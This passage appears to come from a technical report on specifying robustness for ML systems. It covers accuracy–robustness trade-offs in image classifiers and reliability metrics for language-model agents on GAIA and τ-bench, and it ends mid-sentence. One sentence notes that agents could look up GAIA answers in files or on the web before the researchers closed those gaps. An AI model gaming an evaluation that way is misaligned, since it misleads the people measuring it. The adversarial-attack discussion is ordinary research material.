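All these estimates apply to the distribution the testers sample from. In *PRBench*, the network trained on uniform random noise kept its right answer on 70.5% of the altered pictures under strong uniform noise, but on 49.3% under Gaussian noise of the same nominal strength. For the network trained on attacked pictures, the figures were 94.9% and 91.5%, so the effect of the distribution also depends on the system.

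An average failure rate depends as much on how often each kind of degradation occurs as on the form it takes. Suppose a sign reader fails on 0.01% of pictures with a salt film and on 5% of pictures with mud. If 0.1% of the test pictures have mud and the rest have salt, the measured failure rate is about 0.015%. If mud makes up 2% of the dirt on the road, the failure rate there is about 0.11%, seven times as high. Running more trials with the same mix would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Testers who report separate failure rates for salt and mud can recalculate the overall rate once the real frequencies are known.

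Even if the frequencies are uncertain, the failure rate on the road is at most $k$ times the tested rate, as long as no degradation is more than $k$ times as common on the road as in the test. If the largest such ratio is 20, for mud, a tested limit of 0.1% guarantees only 2% on the road. No such $k$ exists for a degradation that is missing from the test. If 0.5% of readings on the road involve reflections that nobody simulated, the reader may fail on all of them, and those failures alone would be five times a tolerance of 0.1%.

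## Trading clean accuracy against robustness

In *PRBench*, the network trained on attacked pictures had a clean accuracy of 83.8%, 11 points lower than the same network with ordinary training. Training a system to withstand attacks often reduces its clean accuracy, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. If it is, a buyer who sets minimums for both clean and worst-case accuracy may ask for a combination that no supplier can meet.

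### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the worst-case error, which is one minus worst-case accuracy, into two parts:

$$\text{worst-case error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The clean error is the share of unaltered inputs that the system gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right when unaltered but wrong under at least one permitted alteration. These inputs lie close to the system's decision boundary, where its answer changes.

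The sign reader gets picture E wrong through a clean lens, so its clean error is 20%. It reads C and D correctly through a clean lens but misreads each under at least one dirt pattern, so its boundary error is 40%. Together they make up the worst-case error of 60%. (The formula assumes that the set of alterations includes "no alteration". The ten dirt patterns don't include a clean lens, but the sum still works because the reader also fails on dirty copies of E.)

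A repair can move error from the clean part to the boundary part. Suppose the supplier trains the reader to recognise E through a clean lens, but one dirt pattern still makes it misread E. The clean error falls to zero, but the boundary error rises to 60%, so the worst-case error stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of the conflict. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer alternates between "no" and "yes" in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. An attacker can move each number by up to $\varepsilon$. A classifier that matches the stripes has no clean error, but its worst-case error is 100% because the attacker can push every number into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always answers "yes" has a 50% error rate in both cases. However, as in the earlier example of the two switches, the attacker also changes the right answer, so the classifier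 that matches the stripes never fails if the reference is $f^*(x')$.

The split also suggests a training method, which Zhang and colleagues call TRADES. The network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,L(f(x), f^*(x)) + \beta \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x), f(x'))\right],$$

where $L$ is a penalty for the difference between two answers. The first term penalises mistakes on clean pictures. The second penalises any change in the answer under the worst alteration, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much this counts. The table shows some of their results, with changes of up to 0.031 per colour value for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 per pixel for MNIST.

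| Weight β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under attack | MNIST, clean | MNIST, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 99.4% | 92.2% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 adds 9.6 points of clean error and removes 33.7 points of boundary error. As the weight rises, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robustness. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11.2 points of accuracy under attack and loses 1.8 points of clean accuracy, while going from 4 to 5 adds only 0.4 points and loses 1.2. On MNIST, robustness improves with almost no loss of clean accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the easier task.

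### A task in which the two goals conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a task on which no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high worst-case accuracy, however much data it learns from. The right answer $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier sees one reliable feature, which equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise, and $d$ weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

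With $d = 900$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. On clean inputs, averaging the weak features is much more accurate than using the reliable one.

Now suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2. Subtracting $0.2y$ from every weak feature moves each one's mean from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$. The weak features then look as they would if the opposite answer were right, and their average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 can't reverse its sign, which is still right 95% of the time.

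A classifier that combines both kinds of feature can't escape the conflict. Counting 1,000 typical inputs shows why:

1. On clean inputs, the weak features follow the pattern of the right answer. The reliable feature agrees with them on 950 inputs and contradicts them on 50.
2. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 errors. On the 50 contradictory inputs, siding with the reliable feature is an error, so the classifier can do this at most 10 times, or 20% of the time.
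3. Under attack, the weak features follow the pattern of the wrong answer. The reliable feature now contradicts them on 950 inputs. On the other 50, all features point to the wrong answer.
4. The classifier can't tell a contradictory input that somebody attacked from one that nobody did. It therefore still sides with the reliable feature at most 20% of the time, which gives it 190 right answers out of 950. If it has used up its 10 errors on contradictory inputs, it gets the other 50 wrong.

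Its worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 19%. (Making the 10 errors on inputs where the features agree would gain it even less.) In general, if the reliable feature is right with probability $p$ and the clean error is at most $\delta$, worst-case accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on worst-case accuracy is 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the reliable feature. Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore lowers the limit by 76 points.

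The proof requires an attacker who can change each weak feature by at least $2\eta$, here 0.2. If the attacker could change each one by only 0.05, the average of the weak features would still be right 93.3% of the time under attack and 99.9% of the time on clean inputs, so there would be little trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

Tsipras and colleagues also looked for this pattern in real data. They trained simple classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, starting with the pixels most strongly related to the answer and then adding weaker ones. Beyond a certain point, adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy grew with the strength of the attacks used in training, from 2.6 points for changes of up to 2/255 per colour value to 5.7 points for 4/255 and 12.6 points for 8/255.

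### Whether the conflict is inherent

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, doubt that image recognition resembles this constructed task. They measured the distance between the closest images of different classes in four standard datasets. For CIFAR-10, that distance is 0.212, while the usual attacks change an image by at most 0.031. For MNIST, the figures are 0.737 and 0.1. Siedel and colleagues later used the distance between classes to choose a noise level.

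They prove that if any two possible pictures from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can have 100% clean accuracy and 100% worst-case accuracy against alterations smaller than $r$. This classifier gives each picture the label of the nearest possible picture.

The weak premise is the one about "any two possible pictures", because Yang and colleagues, like Siedel and colleagues, could only measure collected ones. They acknowledge this and argue that close pairs must be rare, since the test sets contain hardly any, but an attacker looks for rare cases. The digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered don't contradict the proof, because the permitted change of 0.4 per pixel was slightly more than half the distance of 0.737. For CIFAR-10, though, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which worst-case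 accuracy levelled off near 90% as networks and training sets grew, partly because some of the attacked pictures also fooled people. So possible pictures of different classes can be closer together than the collected ones suggest.

Still, an overlap that stops progress at around 90% can't explain why Yang and colleagues' networks did so much worse. The network they trained on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures got 99.8% of its training pictures right when clean and 93.5% under attack. On new pictures, it got 83.5% and 43.5%. A network can therefore be accurate on both clean and attacked versions of its training pictures, but much of that accuracy doesn't carry over to new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them, reduced the problem. On pictures of house numbers, it raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy from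 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout still gave a higher clean accuracy, 96.7%.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how a shortage of data can cause the loss of clean accuracy even if a perfect solution exists. The argument applies to a system that predicts a number as a weighted sum of three measurements. Suppose the true weights are 1, 0 and 2, and the system learns the smallest weights that fit its examples.

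- It first sees one example with the measurements (0, 0, 1) and the answer 2. The smallest weights that fit are 0, 0 and 2, so only the first weight is wrong.
- It then sees an extra example with the measurements (1, 1, 0) and the correct answer 1. The smallest weights that fit both are 0.5, 0.5 and 2, so the first weight has improved but the second has become wrong.

If the two measurements are independent with mean zero, and in practice the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75, so the extra example made the system worse even though it was correct. One more example, (1, 0, 0) with the answer 1, would fix all three weights. Training on altered pictures can make a network worse in the same way, because it adds many examples of one kind without enough of the others.

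If this explanation is right, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink with more data, as Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues found almost the opposite. Training on attacked pictures improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it when there were many. Both findings can be true. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical result by Min and others in which the loss from training against weak attacks first grows with the amount of data and then disappears. For attacks strong enough to change the right answer, the loss remains even with unlimited data.

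The extra data need no labels. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes a method called robust self-training, in which developers train an ordinary network on the labelled pictures, let it label a large number of unlabelled ones, and then train a robust network on both. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the conflict entirely for weighted sums without noise in the answers, given unlimited unlabelled data. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled pictures and attacks of up to 8/255, it reduced the conflict:

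| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| On attacked pictures | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| On attacked pictures, with unlabelled pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled pictures | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adding the unlabelled pictures raised both the clean and the robust accuracy of both robust methods. Ordinary training benefits from them too, so the fair comparison is between networks that were all trained with them. In that comparison, training on attacked pictures lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 points without the unlabelled pictures.

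Newer training methods also try to lose less clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied borderline training pictures, which a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack a tenth as strong as usual. Weakening the attacks on these pictures during training hardly changed the network's robustness and could improve its clean accuracy, while weakening the attacks on all the other pictures made the network much less robust. The paper's method, which includes milder attacks on the borderline pictures, reportedly improves both clean and robust accuracy compared with 18 other methods. Those are all methods for robust training or for improving its trade-off, so the comparison shows that earlier methods gave up some clean accuracy unnecessarily, but not whether robust training can avoid the loss entirely.

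The disagreement is mostly about which premise fits real data. The proof by Tsipras and colleagues assumes that some alterations make an input look like an ordinary input with a different right answer, while the proof by Yang and colleagues assumes that none do. Specification writers can check which premise holds for their own degradation model, for example by showing altered pictures to people. If people can't tell an altered 60 from an ordinary 80, the set of alterations is too large, and no training will fix the conflict. If people can easily tell them apart, the loss of clean accuracy comes from the data and the training method, and it is reasonable to ask the supplier to reduce it.

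### What robustness has cost so far

Papers on robust training rarely state how accurate the network would have been without it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates this difference for 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, in four test settings. The table gives the average gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between the robust models and the best ordinary model on the same pictures, and between the robust models and an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. The last column gives the most robust model's clean accuracy in each setting, then its accuracy under AutoAttack.

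| Setting | Robust models | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only | Most robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 75.1% / 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 78.8% / 62.1% |

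A buyer who chooses an average robust model over the most accurate ordinary model available gives up between 7.7 and 29.5 points of clean accuracy. Robust training accounts for only part of this gap, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures and in some cases more training data. The gap between robust and ordinary models with matched architectures, between 3.5 and 17.5 points, is closer to the accuracy lost through robust training.

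Even the matched figures are rough. Bunzel found an architecture to compare for 184 models, but 94 of these matches are proxies, meaning related architectures with a published ordinary accuracy. The figure of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 is probably too high, because a CIFAR-10 result seems to have ended up in the comparison. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which is 20.21 points below its proxy. That puts the proxy at 95.34%, the same figure the paper gives for it on CIFAR-10, a much easier collection with ten classes instead of a hundred. The paper's typical matched accuracy for CIFAR-100 is 80.75%. The 14.0 points from exact matches are therefore a better estimate, although they rest on only ten models.

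*VanillaBench* has a single author, and its figure captions partly contradict its tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the tables give an average of 87.5%. The models date from 2018 to 2024, so the table doesn't cover newer methods. The trend within that period is favourable. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best ordinary accuracy rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%.

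Two results suggest that the loss of clean accuracy isn't fixed. In two settings, at least one robust model had clean accuracy about 0.4 points higher than its matched ordinary model. On CIFAR-10 with input changes of up to 8/255, the robust model that came closest to the best ordinary one was 4.3 points behind, and it combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

### Why random degradation often costs less

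All these costs are for robustness to deliberate attacks. The task constructed by Tsipras and colleagues also shows why random noise is different. Suppose that instead of an attack, every feature, including the reliable one, picks up independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, a much larger change per feature than the attacker's 0.2. The noise raises the standard deviation of the average of the 900 weak features from 0.033 to 0.047, so their mean of 0.1 is still more than two standard deviations from zero.

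| Classifier | Clean | Attack of up to 0.2 per feature | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 900 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 98.3% |
| Reliable feature only | 95.0% | 95.0% | 80.7% |

The classifier that is best on clean inputs is also best on inputs with random noise. The noise mostly cancels out across 900 features, but it can't cancel out on the single reliable feature. A developer who trained a classifier to resist attacks would therefore choose the one that does worse under noise.

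Real networks show a similar difference, at least in how much clean accuracy they lose. In *PRBench*, training on random noise lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 points, compared with the 11 points for training on attacked pictures. The loss from noise training isn't always negligible, though, since the networks Siedel and colleagues trained this way lost 3.1 points.

Raghunathan and colleagues found that training for robustness to rotations of up to 30 degrees, combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture, did not reduce clean accuracy. An ordinary network classified 94.6% of clean pictures correctly, but only 0.2% under the worst combination of rotation and shift that a systematic search found. Training on randomly turned and shifted pictures raised these figures to 95.1% and 67.7%, and training on the worst of ten random versions of each picture gave 95.0% and 73.9%. The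 test used the worst case for each picture rather than an average, so clean accuracy held up because of the kind of alteration. Turning and shifting a picture involves choosing only three numbers, whereas adjusting every pixel involves choosing thousands.

Natural degradation also tends to be recognisable, so a network can use fine detail when a picture is clean and rely on the outlines of the digits when it's muddy. Even if mud hides a sign completely and makes some error unavoidable, that need not affect the network's answers on clean pictures. In the constructed task, the classifier has to apply the same rule to attacked and ordinary inputs because they look alike.

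Developers can also gain some robustness without special training. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image classifiers on photographs with random changes, overlaid patterns, simulated corruptions and other alterations, none of which used the network's gradients. They measured the share of correctly classified photographs that a model misclassified after an alteration. On average, this share fell by 3.2 points with each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in model size. The models with more data also tended to be larger, so the two effects partly overlap. For the best model, the share was still 10.3%. Larger models also need more computing power, which may be a more serious drawback for a camera in a car than losing a point of clean accuracy.

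### Choosing a model for a deployment

Suppose a carmaker can choose between two sign readers. Model 1 reads 95% of clean pictures and 60% of degraded ones correctly, and model 2 reads 90% and 80%. If a share $\pi$ of all pictures is degraded, their overall accuracies are

$$0.95\,(1-\pi) + 0.60\,\pi \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.90\,(1-\pi) + 0.80\,\pi.$$

Model 2 is 5 points less accurate than Model 1 on clean pictures and 20 points more accurate on degraded ones. If $\pi$ is the share of pictures that are degraded, the two models have the same average accuracy when $5(1-\pi) = 20\pi$, which gives $\pi = 5/25 = 20\%$.

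| Share of degraded pictures | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.25% | 89.5% |
| 20% | 88% | 88% |
| 40% | 81% | 86% |

Model 2 is therefore better once more than 20% of pictures are degraded. For any two models, the break-even share is the robust model's loss on clean inputs divided by the sum of that loss and its gain on degraded inputs. If the robust model loses nothing on clean inputs, as with the rotated and shifted pictures, it is better at any share of degraded inputs.

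The calculation assumes that every error is equally serious. If errors on degraded pictures did three times as much harm, perhaps because drivers can't see the signs well either, the break-even share would fall to 5/65, or about 8%. The calculation also assumes that the share of degraded pictures stays the same all year. If 40% of pictures are degraded in the three winter months and 5% in the rest of the year, the average is 13.75%, which favours model 1, but model 1 is 5 points less accurate throughout the winter. A carmaker that cares about winter driving should set a minimum accuracy for the winter months as well as for the whole year.

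The break-even share is a poor guide for attacks, because attackers repeat what works, so the share of attacked pictures depends partly on which model the designer picks. Yang and colleagues point out that self-driving cars rarely come across manipulated street signs, so a designer might be tempted to forgo robustness altogether. In the CIFAR-10 results with unlabelled pictures, the TRADES network loses 6.7 points on clean pictures compared with the ordinary one and gains 62.8 under attack, so it is more accurate overall only if attackers manipulate more than 9.6% of all pictures. A separate minimum for worst-case accuracy avoids having to guess what share of pictures will be attacked.

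If the car can detect a dirty lens, the carmaker can use both models, model 1 for clean pictures and model 2 for dirty ones. With 20% dirty pictures and a perfect detector, the pair gets 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% right, compared with 88% for either model alone. If the detector misjudges 10% of clean pictures and 10% of dirty ones, this falls to 91.2%, assuming its mistakes are unrelated to how hard a picture is to read.

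## Language models and agents

A sign reader outputs one of a few numbers, and it always gives the same answer for the same picture. A language model produces free text, and many different texts can be right. An agent is a language model that also calls software tools, often in a long series of steps, to search the web, change a booking or issue a refund. Both can respond differently to the same request, so a tester can't attribute every change in output to a degraded input. Their inputs can also go wrong in more places, because users mistype, speech recognisers transcribe words incorrectly, retrieved documents are out of date, and tools fail.

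### Scoring text and actions

Testers don't need to compare texts if they can check the result. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, an agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state, whatever the agent said to the customer. In GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, each question has one short correct answer.

If the actions themselves matter, testers can compare the agent's tool calls with a reference list. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects scores for this. The strictest requires every tool and argument to match, while others give partial credit, such as the share of arguments that are right. If a booking needs a passenger, origin, destination and date, an agent that gets only the date wrong scores 75% for its arguments, but the passenger has a ticket for the wrong day. For actions that are hard to undo, a specification should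 use the strictest score.

The reference for all these scores should be what the user wanted, which isn't always what reached the model. Engineers usually rate speech recognisers by their word error rate, the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Suppose a customer says "Move my flight to the thirteenth of May". One speech recogniser writes "thirtieth" instead of "thirteenth", which is one error in eight words, or a word error rate of 12.5%. Another drops "my", "the" and "of", for a rate of 37.5%. An agent can still choose the right day from the second transcript, but it will book the wrong day from the first, and nothing in that transcript reveals the mistake. Word error rate is therefore a poor severity scale for an agent that acts on names, numbers and dates. A requirement could instead state how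 often the recogniser gets those words wrong.

Typing errors differ in whether they change the meaning of a question. "Hypertenson" still clearly means high blood pressure, so the correct answer stays the same. But a patient who types "hypotension" instead has asked about the opposite condition, and the most one can expect is that the model notices a conflict with the rest of the message and asks which was meant. A test of medical questions should report the two kinds of error separately, because training can reduce the model's mistakes on the first kind but may not be able to do much about the second.

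### Separating degradation from chance

Setting a language model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero doesn't make its answers fully repeatable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes the remaining variation to causes such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. If a model changes 15% of its answers when users make typing errors, the errors may have had a large effect or none, depending on how many answers would have changed anyway.

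A language model's answers can vary even when its input stays the same. Testers can measure this variation by running the clean inputs twice. To attribute a difference to degradation, they need the gap between clean and degraded runs to be larger than the gap between the two sets of clean runs. In an invented example, a carmaker replaces its sign reader with a vision-language model whose answers vary. The carmaker tests it on five signs, each with one dirty copy, and the model gives either the right number or one particular wrong number.

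| Picture | Right, clean | Right, dirty | Two clean runs differ | Clean and dirty run differ | Two dirty runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| D | 80% | 50% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| E | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 18% |
| Average | 84% | 68% | 20% | 25.6% | 20.8% |

Between clean and dirty runs, 25.6% of the answers differ, but 20% differ between two clean runs, so the excess is only 5.6 percentage points. A tester who compared only clean with dirty runs would attribute the whole 25.6% to the dirt. The 20% has to be subtracted because answers can vary even when the dirt has no effect on them, as they do for picture C.

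Picture E shows that the correction can also go wrong. Dirt lowers the model's accuracy on E from 50% to 10%, yet the excess is zero. If a model's clean answers are a coin toss between two numbers, any other answer differs from them half the time, however the other answer came about. Comparing dirty runs with each other solves this. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities that the model gives answer $k$ on the clean and the degraded input, and let $D$ be the share of pairs of runs that differ, with c for clean and d for degraded. Then

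$$2D_{\text{cd}} - D_{\text{cc}} - D_{\text{dd}} = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

This measure is zero only if degradation leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. It is 0 for A and C, 0.02 for B, 0.18 for D and 0.32 for E, so the degradation affects E the most. The calculation needs at least two runs per input in each condition. For free text, somebody also has to decide when two answers mean the same thing.

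The formula detects a change but can't show whether the answers got worse, so it only supplements accuracy. When labels are available, the 16-point drop in average accuracy already averages out the variation between runs, if there are enough runs.

A buyer may want to limit the variation itself. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends reporting how often an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at a task. Like probabilistic robustness, this score distinguishes between systems with the same average accuracy. With five attempts per task, an agent that has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt scores 59%, while one that always solves the same 90% of tasks scores 90%. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines this score with two severity scales, one for changes to the task and one for infrastructure failures, to show whether repeated success becomes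 less likely as conditions get worse.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which the companies had released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA questions and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Their robustness score is the accuracy under a perturbation divided by the baseline accuracy, capped at 1:

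$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{perturbed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{baseline}}},\; 1\right).$$

They calculated this ratio for three kinds of perturbation and averaged the results. For tool faults, they made calls fail at random with errors such as timeouts and server errors. For changes in the environment, they altered formats but not content, for example by renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. For prompts, they had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

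The scores come from Princeton's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table shows the lowest and middle scores among the agents listed on two Princeton pages, the *Benchmark* page for GAIA and *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The τ-bench page lists only 13 agents, apparently because it predates the newest models.

| | Tool faults | Changed formats | Reworded prompts |
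|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, lowest | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| GAIA, median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| τ-bench, lowest | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| τ-bench, median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Most agents lost little or nothing to tool faults and changed formats, but a typical agent lost 18% of its GAIA accuracy when the question was worded carelessly. Rabanser and colleagues call this contrast counterintuitive. They suggest that rewording does more harm on GAIA than on airline tasks because an agent that misunderstands a GAIA question may start an entirely different web search, whereas an airline agent has only a few valid actions.

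The fault test was milder than it sounds, which may explain part of the contrast. Each call has a 20% chance of a fault, but according to the published pseudocode, the test software then automatically retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so a fault reaches the agent in only about 2% of its calls. In a task with ten calls, the chance that at least one fault reaches the agent is 19%.

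The faults are also easy to recognise. Nine in ten are explicit failures, such as timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures, and the rest are truncated, malformed or empty replies. None is a plausible but wrong value, such as yesterday's price. In the pseudocode, a failed attempt never carries out the requested action, so retrying is always safe. In practice, a refund may go through but its confirmation may be lost, and an agent that retries then pays the customer twice. A requirement about tool faults should therefore cover wrong values and lost confirmations.

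Robustness is one of three components of the overall reliability score. Another is consistency, which covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar resources. For a task with success rate $\hat p$, the outcome part is

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2,$$

which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Averaged over tasks and both benchmarks, it ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run more reliably than they kept them in the same order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

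The third component, predictability, measures how well an agent's confidence matches its results. Recent models estimate their overall success rate better, but not all of them are less confident on the tasks they go on to fail. The most accurate agent on the dashboard solves 80% of tasks, but when a task it solved is compared with one it failed, its confidence is higher on the solved task only 54% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. An agent like this can't decide well when to hand a task over to a person.

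Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of model releases raised reliability much less than accuracy. They used one software framework per benchmark, so other frameworks might give different results. Before the final version, they had to close gaps that let agents find GAIA's answers in a file or on the web. Such gaps are particularly bad for a robustness test, because an agent that looks up the answer doesn't need to understand the degraded question.

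### What the ratio hides

The ratio doesn't show which tasks fail, because losses and gains can cancel out, as in the multiple-choice tests with *perturber*. For example, an agent that solves tasks 1 to 6 of ten normally and tasks 3 to 8 under tool faults has a ratio of 1, even though it fails tasks 1 and 2 under faults and its users may depend on them.

A ratio can also make a poor agent look good. Three more pages of the dashboard, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*, give these results for τ-bench:

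| Agent | Baseline accuracy | Tool faults | Changed formats | Reworded prompts | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 1.000 | 0.938 | 1.000 | 0.979 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 1.000 | 0.894 | 0.872 | 0.922 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 0.973 |

Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, has the highest robustness of the three, but it fails four out of five tasks even without perturbation.

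Haiku's score is the least certain because it is based on the fewest successes. The published accuracies are consistent with 16, 47 and 62 successes in 78 runs, which would mean three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. If those counts are right, Haiku's score of 0.938 for changed formats means that it succeeded 15 times instead of 16, while GPT-5.5 would have had to lose four successes to get a similar ratio.

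One can estimate from the consistency scores how much the ratios vary by chance. The scores imply that three identical runs gave mixed results on seven of Haiku's 26 tasks and on five of GPT-5.5's. Each mixed task adds about 1 to the variance of the number of successes. If the perturbed runs vary as much as the clean ones, the difference between a clean and a perturbed set of runs has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{7+7} = 3.7$ successes for Haiku and $\sqrt{5+5} = 3.2$ for GPT-5.5. Dividing these by the baselines of 16 and 62 successes gives an uncertainty of 0.23 for Haiku's ratio and 0.05 for GPT-5.5's. Haiku's ratio is more uncertain mainly because its baseline is lower, since the number of successes varies almost equally for both agents. Even GPT-5.2's drop from 47 successes to 41 under reworded prompts is only 1.7 standard deviations.

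If a perturbation had no effect, chance would put the ratio above 1 about as often as below it. The cap counts any ratio above 1 as 1, so chance can only lower the score. With the uncertainties above, a harmless perturbation would score about 0.91 on average for Haiku and 0.98 for GPT-5.5.

The cap also hides real gains, which can be a sign of a faulty test. One example question in the paper is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of its rewordings already mentions France and Paris, so the agent can skip two steps. If other rewordings lose information, the cap counts their harm in full but limits the credit for the easier ones. The paper describes instructing GPT-4o to preserve the meaning and filtering out rewordings shorter than ten characters, but it describes no human check.

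As with the sign reader, a contract that sets minimum accuracies would be better than one that limits the ratio. To show the effect on individual tasks, the tester can also report how many tasks the agent stopped completing under the perturbation and how many it started completing, alongside the same counts for a second set of clean runs.

### Why safety violations stay out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the overall reliability score. They define safety as how well an agent keeps to set rules, such as verifying a customer's identity or refunding the correct amount, and how little harm any violation does. Their safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

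Rabanser and colleagues argue that rare, severe failures would barely affect an average score. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of its runs and is otherwise harmless has a safety score of 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, the catastrophes would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, and a slight improvement in handling typing errors would offset that. They therefore set a hard constraint that the safety scores must not worsen.

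The same objection applies to the safety score, which is also an average. An agent with minor violations in 4% of its runs also scores 0.99. A specification should instead limit the rate of violations at each level of severity. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. Even if these were independent and none had a severe violation, they would only show, by the 3/n rule, that the rate of severe violations is probably below 2.3%.

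A requirement for degraded inputs also has to count violations in the degraded runs. The robustness ratios use only accuracy, so they treat an agent that gives up after a timeout and one that invents a refund amount as equal failures, even though only the second costs the airline money.

### When a model is the judge

People can't read every transcript, so testers often have another language model score them. Rabanser and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to look for rule violations, list judging by a language model as a limitation of their work. The judge's mistakes can hide an effect of degradation or create a false one.

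Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a share $v$ of its runs. The judge flags a share $s$ of the real violations and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the correct runs. The reported rate is then

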